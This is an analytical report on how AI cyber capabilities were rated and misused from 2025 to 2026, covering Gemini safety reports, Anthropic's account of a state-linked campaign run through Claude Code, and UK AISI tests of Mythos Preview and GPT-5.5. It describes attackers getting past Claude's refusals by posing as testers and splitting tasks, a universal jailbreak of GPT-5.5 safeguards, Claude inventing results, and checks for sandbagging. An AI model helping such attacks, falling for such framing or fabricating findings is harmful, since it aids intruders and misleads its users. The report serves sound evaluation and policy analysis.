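Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company uses the challenges to rate a model. Staff run the full set of early-warning tests for a new frontier model's first outside release, and test later versions if they are materially more capable. The 50 challenges now form a "key skills" benchmark covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden.

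Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as a solution. This is even more lenient than OpenAI's twelve attempts. A model that succeeds only 2% of the time has a 78% chance of at least one success in 75 attempts (1 − 0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 0.78). The leniency makes sense for an early warning, which is meant to catch abilities that a model shows only rarely.

Google DeepMind concentrated on the 12 hard challenges and gave results for the easier ones only in a chart. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. On two of these, it found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Experts read the transcripts and counted both because they decided it could probably have solved them as intended. Without them, it would have solved 9, still well ahead of the earlier models. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair. Gemini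 3 Pro had fewer attempts than the 100 given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could take more steps in each and had extra tools, including web search.

This result put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold, though the report's text doesn't state what score triggers the alert. The company then had to judge whether the model had also reached the critical level. It had expected the original challenges to become too easy, and had worked with the same outside firm on a harder set that simulates whole attacks. A challenge in this set might require the model to scout a network, exploit one flaw, map the machines behind it and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro solved 0 of 13 from start to finish.

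The company's cybersecurity experts review the results and decide whether the model has reached the critical level, leaving a safety margin for flaws in the tests. If they can't rule it out, they record that and apply safeguards accordingly. Google DeepMind initially did this when assessing Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for risks involving biological and other weapons, but further analysis cleared the model. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recorded that the model had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks.

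In response, Google DeepMind released the model with precautionary safeguards. It used filters and additional training to stop the model from giving concrete help with attacks, while still letting it discuss known vulnerabilities and explain textbook material.

### How much the zero proves

The 13 end-to-end challenges test whether a model can carry out an attack alone, but the critical level depends on how much the model helps people to attack. A model that completes four of five stages scores zero, the same as one that fails immediately, yet it could be very useful to an attacker who can handle the fifth. Google DeepMind itself expects even partial automation of the key skills to make attacks cheaper.

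So the score of zero is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not run these attacks unaided, but weaker evidence that it offered attackers little help. The company called the results preliminary and put off publishing the details. The number of stages the model completed in each challenge would be far more informative.

A zero could also mean that the model was deliberately underperforming. Google DeepMind found transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly identified its environment as artificial, but no examples of deliberate underperformance. It ran automated checks for underperformance in every risk area, and staff also read transcripts by hand in the tests of AI research and misalignment, so the evidence for cyber comes mainly from the automated checks.

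### The rating from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

| Model | Hard challenges solved | End-to-end challenges solved | Cyber alert threshold | Cyber critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1 of 12 | Set did not yet exist | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | 6 of 12 | Not given | Reached, first by 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Reached | Not reached |
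| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not given | Not given | Reached | Not reached |

"Reached" may not mean quite the same thing in every row, because Google DeepMind replaced its framework in September 2025, between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The new version put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, set off the alert again but would not help attackers enough to meet the critical level, according to Google's model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the release, criticized Google for publishing only a quick summary of the safety tests it had run.

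With Gemini 4, Google became more cautious about who got the model first. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, was going initially to selected cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program. Google announced a second model, Carbon, on 28 October, and it also went to defenders first. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as the company's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. Thirteen days later, Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

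These release decisions don't show whether either model has reached the critical level. Giving defenders a head start suggests that Google took the models' cyber abilities seriously, but a company might do that with a model above or below that level. The framework also allows general release of a model above the critical level if Google's written safety argument passes review. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) formally assesses Argon against the critical level in its cybersecurity chapter, which also has a section on independent testing.

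Google also published its own results for Carbon, run without guardrails, on three security benchmarks. TrustList's business directory entry, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, lists the scores as 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, 71.0% on CWE-bench and 54.8% on ExploitGym. None of these scores can be converted into an estimate of expected harm.

### What outsiders have found

Google DeepMind had outsiders test Gemini 3 Pro's cyber abilities before it settled the rating, but it published only a short summary of their findings. The testers, who used a similar earlier version, reported that the model was faster than humans at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but struggled with hard ones. The company's security team judged these findings consistent with its internal results.

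That summary is of little use as an independent check. It gives no scores and doesn't name the testers, and Google DeepMind refers to "evaluator(s)", so it isn't clear whether there was more than one. Readers therefore can't tell whether the firm that supplied the challenges also did the outside testing. Google DeepMind also used the findings in deciding the rating, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that the rating is right.

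Government testing could provide a better check. TrustList notes that Google entered Carbon in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported results from the institute's hardest cyber range on 1 December, but only for OpenAI models. The institute expects to test other developers' models. A Gemini result on that range would be especially useful because it would show how Google's best model performs on a whole attack designed outside the company.

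Kovacs reported that, according to Google, Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world. If the software's maintainers confirmed the vulnerability, it would be good evidence that Argon can find serious flaws, but not that it can exploit them.

### Whether a repeated alert still means anything

At least four Gemini models have set off the cyber alert without reaching the critical level. Google described its response for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro in almost the same words, promising to continue deploying mitigations. People could easily stop paying attention to such alerts. The review of Gemini 3.1 Pro summed up Google's account as mostly "nothing to see here" and noted that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached all the same alerts.

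Some alerts will come well before any model reaches the critical level, because safeguards could arrive too late if the company waited until it was sure. An unnecessary alert takes some staff time and leads the model to refuse some harmless requests, but releasing an unprotected model that can help cause severe harm would be much worse. The alert has had at least one consequence, since Gemini 3 Pro launched with cyber safeguards that the company described as precautionary.

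This reply defends the first alert well, but I would not extend it to the fourth without more information. The alert is either on or off, so it looked the same when Gemini solved 6 of the hard challenges as when it solved 11. Only one hard challenge remains unsolved, so the original benchmark can hardly measure further progress. The end-to-end challenges can, but a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to completing one. If Google DeepMind published the stages each model completed, outsiders could see models getting closer even while the formal rating stayed the same.

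An alert can also stop going off without the models becoming less capable. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. Google DeepMind said this was because its updated framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That explanation may well be right, and the company kept the safeguards in place, but outsiders can't check the recalibration without knowing the old and new thresholds.

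## Anthropic's report of a state-linked espionage campaign run with Claude Code

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

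Anthropic published its full account in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Its threat intelligence team noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the campaign, banned the accounts, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities. Anthropic named the group responsible GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

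The hackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs by itself. They built a system around it that gave Claude one small task at a time and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools, most of them open source. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers hid the overall purpose and posed as a security firm testing defences. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

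In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". In the "vibe hacking" cases it reported that summer, people still closely directed the operations.

### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic has described what the figure measures in several ways. In the full report, it is the share of "tactical work" that the AI did independently, with people contributing 10 to 20% of total effort. In the shorter post, it is the share of the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress about the case in December. In the hearing record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), his spoken statement applies the figure to work that had previously required humans, and his written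 statement applies it to the campaign's tasks. These measures wouldn't all give the same number, since a count of tasks, for example, would include a four-second login and a four-hour search as one task each.

Anthropic based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not publish the calculation. The full report gives some timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a stolen database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time in these examples, mostly less than the 10 to 20% of the work that Anthropic attributes to them. Anthropic was presumably measuring something other than hours, or including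 human work that the examples leave out.

The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the system. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described this as the hardest and most labour-intensive part of the operation for the humans involved. A group without capable programmers could not have got Claude to do its 80 to 90%. Most of the attempted break-ins failed, so the figure is not a success rate either.

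Graham also told Congress that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. This estimate, which he called preliminary, is probably more useful for judging the danger than the earlier one because it measures how much labour the hackers saved.

The table shows in general terms who did what.

| Stage | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organizations |
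| Surveying a target | Mapped its systems and identified the valuable ones | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found and tested weaknesses and wrote exploit code | Approved the move from surveying to attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched it and sorted it by intelligence value | Made the final choice of what to take |
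| Keeping records | Documented each stage | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. These determined whom to attack, whether to go ahead and what to steal. Klein told CyberScoop that this human involvement was why Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic. The headline of the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is more accurate than "without substantial human intervention".

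It isn't clear whether Claude needed these approvals or the hackers wanted them for their own reasons. Graham said the attack "fundamentally required" a human at several points. But an intelligence service would probably want a person to decide what to steal from a foreign government even if a model could make that decision well.

### Claude's errors, and errors about the campaign

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If Anthropic calculated the 80 to 90% figure by counting requests or tasks, Claude's useless work probably raised it.

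The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error in the shorter post, which had described Claude as making "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second", so the first version had exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, still gave the uncorrected speed when he wrote about the December hearing in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. He also described the targets as American, whereas Graham had referred to foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, but that was roughly the number the group had targeted.

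Anthropic wrote in its full report that the tempo "proves" the hackers were using an autonomous model and not an interactive assistant. The corrected speed, several requests per second, is too fast for a person to have typed each one. But ordinary scanning software is also fast, and the hackers had written a program to manage the campaign, so speed alone can't distinguish Claude's decisions from conventional automation.

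### What outsiders could not check

Security researchers most often complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces that intruders leave behind, such as the internet addresses they used or the digital fingerprints of their files. Defenders search their own networks for these traces, and a match would have given them independent evidence of the campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing that defenders could act on. The Stack contrasted it with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China that used language models. Volexity had included indicators, so it was possible to report such a case in a way that others could check.

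Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators privately to technology companies, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. Graham told Congress the same and added that the recipients included other frontier AI developers. This answers the complaint about defence fairly well, at least for the organizations that received the indicators. It also means that some outsiders could test Anthropic's account, though it gives the public nothing to check.

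Publishing indicators would not have settled how capable Claude was, because they can help show that someone broke into a network, and perhaps who did it, but not how much of the work an AI did. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really sped up and which could have been done with standard tools. Determining that would require prompts, code and records of failures. The Debrief suggested that such material might be withheld because detailed logs could help imitators and complicate law enforcement.

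Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic itself wrote that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard tools, and Graham testified that they had produced no fundamentally new methods. The disagreement is about whether this makes the case unimportant. If one person can run attacks that used to need ten, the number of attacks can grow a lot without any new technique. But an organization that can already detect these techniques has less to fear from more attacks that use them, and Anthropic has not explained why most of the attempts failed.

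Anthropic's account is at least technically plausible. CyberScoop noted that New York University researchers had built a similar system earlier in 2025 that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get Claude to cooperate so much more than other users can. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quoted him asking why models gave these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time". But the 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, and Anthropic did not publish how often Claude refused. Anthropic said Claude cooperated because the attackers falsely claimed to be doing defensive testing and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless. This explanation is plausible because security professionals make similar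 requests for legitimate reasons.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it advised security teams to adopt AI for defence and sells AI they could use. So did LeCun's employer, which released open models. But Anthropic also disclosed unflattering facts, including that hackers fooled its safeguards and that its model made up results. The case that a campaign took place seems fairly good to me, particularly after Graham's sworn testimony. The percentage deserves much less confidence, because it is an interested party's estimate made with an unpublished method.

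The attribution to China also relies on trust. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence that he couldn't reveal. The Debrief reported that China's Foreign Ministry rejected the accusation, saying it was made without evidence.

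Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where detection was likely, when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Graham's testimony conflicts with this, since he said the group invested heavily in network infrastructure to avoid detection. A simpler explanation is that Claude worked well for the hackers' purposes and they expected to go undetected for a while.

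The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams widely use. The entry matches the reported actions to more than twenty standard techniques, which is useful to defenders and fills a gap that one of Anthropic's critics had complained about. But it offers no separate evidence that those actions took place. Every technique has the same single citation, and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about attribution, referring to a "likely China nexus" group.

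### Anthropic's judgment of the same models

Anthropic had no formal cyber rating to compare with the campaign, because its main safety policy has no cyber threshold. It had recently published a less formal judgment that AI models had become "genuinely useful" for cyber operations, both good and bad, based partly on tests in which the models' cyber abilities had doubled in six months. Graham told Congress that models could not do most basic security tasks two years earlier, could do them reliably by 2024, and in 2025 had begun to beat humans in some competitions.

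The campaign is consistent with that judgment, but almost any successful misuse would have been, because "useful" is such a weak standard. The campaign and the judgment are also not independent, since Anthropic had been tracking real attacks as well as running tests, and may have known about this campaign when it formed its view.

OpenAI's High threshold, which covers removing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, is a more demanding standard. Letting one operator do the work of ten seems close to removing a bottleneck, but people had to approve each important step, and nobody outside the investigation knows how well protected the breached organizations were. If Anthropic had been using OpenAI's thresholds, it would have had good reason to consider a High rating after the campaign, but there isn't enough public evidence for outsiders to say that the model met the threshold.

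The campaign also suggests that puzzle scores can understate how useful a model is to attackers. Anthropic did not name the version of Claude involved. Its newest model in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, failed most of the Cybench puzzles. If the hackers used that model or an older one, it still did a lot of work for them. Competition puzzles are designed to be difficult, whereas much of the work in a real intrusion is searching, sorting and trying one password after another.

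### Why recorded misuse is only a minimum

If Anthropic's account is accurate, a skilled group with Claude could do at least what GTG-1002 did in September 2025. The account doesn't show how much more the group could have done, or what Claude could have done alone.

Evaluators try to find the hardest thing a model can do, but attackers have little reason to test its limits. They leave most known vulnerabilities unexploited, and a group that can get in with a stolen password doesn't need a zero-day. Criminals usually want the easiest attack that makes money.

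Anthropic can also see only what people do with Claude, and a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with any developer. Anthropic's larger studies have the same limitation. One covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The study includes only people Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than those it missed.

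Anthropic's next major misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. Judging ability by recorded attacks would therefore make Anthropic's strongest models look the least dangerous. Lack of demand doesn't fully explain the absence of recorded attacks, since one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

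### How the method spread in 2026

Anthropic wrote in the September 2026 report that the approach it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Attackers no longer had to build their own system, which Klein had called the hardest part, because free software such as PentAGI provided much of the same functionality. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political and media organizations and the companies serving them, and got into at least 14. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

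People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit. Anthropic added that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. The share of work done by AI is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an attack does, which is another reason to interpret the 80 to 90% figure cautiously.

Unlike the 2025 campaign, some of these operations involved new vulnerabilities. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates ran Claude continuously to search for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

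These cases bear directly on the part of OpenAI's High threshold that concerns finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. The WordPress case is stronger evidence because the exploit worked on real victims. The Chinese-speaking group confirmed several of the flaws it found, but in its own lab, and confirmation from the manufacturers would be better evidence. Anthropic wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, but they could still have involved new vulnerabilities, since an attacker can find an unknown flaw of a familiar kind.

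Anthropic's evidence was easier to check this time. The report includes indicators of compromise for several groups, along with hackers' aliases and the names of their malware. In one case, a Russian espionage group attacked hotel guests through the hotels' wifi, a method Microsoft had described in its own report in July. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic for what Claude contributed.

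### What the British agency has seen

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that helps organizations protect their computers, learns about attacks from the victims, so its evidence doesn't depend on an AI company's logs. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The NCSC attributed the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks and that developers originally made for authorized security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency wrote that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools were already available to a typical attacker. The frameworks helped attackers by working faster, searching more thoroughly and costing little to run. They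 were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that this could change. It judged that standard security practices could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC's account supports both sides of the 2025 argument: Anthropic's prediction that the method would spread, and Beaumont's point that the attacks use familiar techniques that defenders can already detect. The NCSC and Anthropic both name PentAGI as one of the frameworks in use. The account doesn't confirm anything about GTG-1002 itself. It also describes a "marked rise" rather than giving a count, and because the NCSC depends on organizations reporting incidents, some of the increase could come from victims getting better at recognizing this kind of attack.

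The agency's findings are less informative about any one company's rating because attackers often ran the frameworks on "cheap, capable open models", which governments have tested separately. Other attackers bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. These buyers may not know which model they are using, since Anthropic found one group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model.

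In a 2025 forecast, the NCSC considered it almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027, and this has happened. It also expected the most significant development to be AI helping to find new vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. Anthropic's report contains early examples of this, but the NCSC was not yet seeing it in the attacks it described in November.

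About a week later, the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organization. The two posts are compatible, because the first was about attacks that had already happened, many of them run on cheap models, and the second was about what the best models could now do.

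## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: similar UK test results, different company decisions

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ordinary customers, with safeguards and a High cyber rating. AISI published results for both models that month, and their scores were too close to rank one above the other.

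The tests only weakly support some commentators' conclusion that Anthropic had been too cautious. AISI's first Mythos results seem to come from an earlier, weaker version than the one Anthropic gave its partners. The tests also didn't cover Anthropic's main concern, the model's ability to write exploits for real, well-protected software.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Over a few weeks, its staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote that the model had found nearly all of them, and developed many of the related exploits, without human steering. In one case, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control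 of the machine.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then assemble those into a complete attack. A model that only finds flaws leaves an attacker with a lot of skilled work to do.

Anthropic attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities" in the model's system card, and did not apply a formal threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the card as stating that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy has no cyber threshold. The commenter was replying to a complaint that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, and suggested that Anthropic had seen a specific threat and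 responded to it. Both views can be right. Anthropic acted cautiously, but its main policy did not require it to, and outsiders could not learn from the policy what would have to change before Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic instead shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including many in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

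Glasswing is a release policy that controls who can use the model, unlike ordinary safeguards, which control what the model will do for any user. It was meant to give defenders a head start, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without protection against misuse. The head start is only useful if the partners fix the flaws they find, and by June Anthropic was describing checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

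### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.5

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* on 23 April 2026. The company had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High, so there was little doubt that GPT-5.5 would get at least that rating. It was harder to determine whether the model had reached Critical.

The evidence for a High rating was strong. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's own cyber range, compared with 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and got past alarms that the older model could not. In tests by the contractor Irregular, it solved 7 of 11 challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 might remove some bottlenecks to attacking at scale by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which is almost the wording of OpenAI's High threshold.

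Two outside results were less dramatic. GPT-5.5 averaged 54% on Irregular's detection-evasion challenges, about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on puzzles and on a benchmark for finding flaws, but its experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly.

To rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI used an internal test called VulnLMP, which gave GPT-5.5 a large computing budget to look for exploits in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. A separate system checked whether apparent exploits worked, so that crashes alone would not count. The model worked for days and found credible flaws in how programs handle memory, some of which gave it partial control, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but judged poorly which leads deserved more work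 and how to develop them.

This is better evidence than most ratings have, because the test closely resembles the zero-day half of the Critical definition. The model fell short even though people supervised and redirected some of the runs. However, OpenAI did not name the software or disclose the budget, and its own framework treats a test result as a lower bound on capability.

If both companies described their models accurately, Mythos Preview could do something that GPT-5.5 could not, which makes the two decisions less inconsistent than they look. Anthropic's findings would have made a Critical rating hard to rule out under OpenAI's framework. But they would not have been enough to confirm one, because Anthropic said much more about how many flaws the model found than about how many hardened systems it could fully break into.

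OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.5 with its strongest safeguards to date. It kept the refusal training and conversation monitoring it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex, and added blocks on large-scale automated searches for flaws and on chaining exploits. Customers who verify their identity can regain some of the blocked abilities through the Trusted Access for Cyber scheme.

OpenAI's case for a general release depended on these safeguards, but AISI broke through an early version of them. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Its jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex had taken longer to develop and worked on a smaller share of requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response and reported that the final set-up blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from separate outside campaigns. AISI could not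 check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

### The first British results

AISI's main cyber tests are 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, at the expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts, Mythos Preview in 68.6%, GPT-5.4 in 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%.

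The gap between the top two is well within the margins of error, which were ±8.0 points for GPT-5.5 and ±8.7 for Mythos. Those margins are probably standard errors, and a 95% range would be about twice as wide, since OpenAI's system card gave an earlier AISI score for GPT-5.5 of 66.7% with a margin of ±15.9. The percentages are also consistent with 21 expert tasks attempted five times each, in which case GPT-5.5's lead would be three more successes in 105 attempts.

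AISI's other main test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete the attack, in 2 of 10 attempts, and also averaged around 22 steps.

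Ten attempts are far too few to rank the models. One standard way to see this is the 95% Wilson interval, which gives the range of underlying success rates that would fit a small number of trials. If p is the share of successes, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals for their success rates are about 11 to 60% for Mythos and 6 to 51% for GPT-5.5. Because the intervals overlap from 11 to 51%, these results are compatible with either model being better, or with no difference.

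AISI judged that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalize models for setting off alerts. It reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's caution that its results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the public version.

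AISI published the GPT-5.5 results on 30 April. That day, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but already available to everyone. Two weeks later, the security expert Schneier (2026) made the same point in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have released Mythos without the restriction, or that it had restricted the model because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

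### A newer Mythos, and three counts for GPT-5.5

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. Both GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos had failed on it, getting stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. AISI therefore learned very little from these failures about whether the models could attack industrial equipment.

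| AISI test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, average success | 68.6% | Not given | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, full completions | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower, full completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Sources differ on how often GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones. OpenAI's system card reports 1 success in 10 attempts, from AISI's testing before the launch. AISI's own first report gave 2 of 10, and its May post gave 3 of 10 without explaining the change. AISI probably repeated the test on different versions of the model. It had worked with pre-release versions, and a caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* labels the model in AISI's later chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". The count of 2 is therefore best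 compared with the first Mythos result, and the count of 3 with the newer one. The differences are also small enough to be chance, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would score 1, 2 or 3 out of 10 in about 72% of tests.

The test result for the newer version of Mythos matters more for judging Anthropic's decision. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies that version as the one Glasswing partners received on 7 April. So the widely reported tie was between GPT-5.5 and a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic had restricted.

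With the right version, Mythos is ahead on both ranges, with 9 completions in 20 attempts compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. This is decent evidence, but not proof, that Mythos was better at whole attacks on undefended networks.

### How long a task the models can complete

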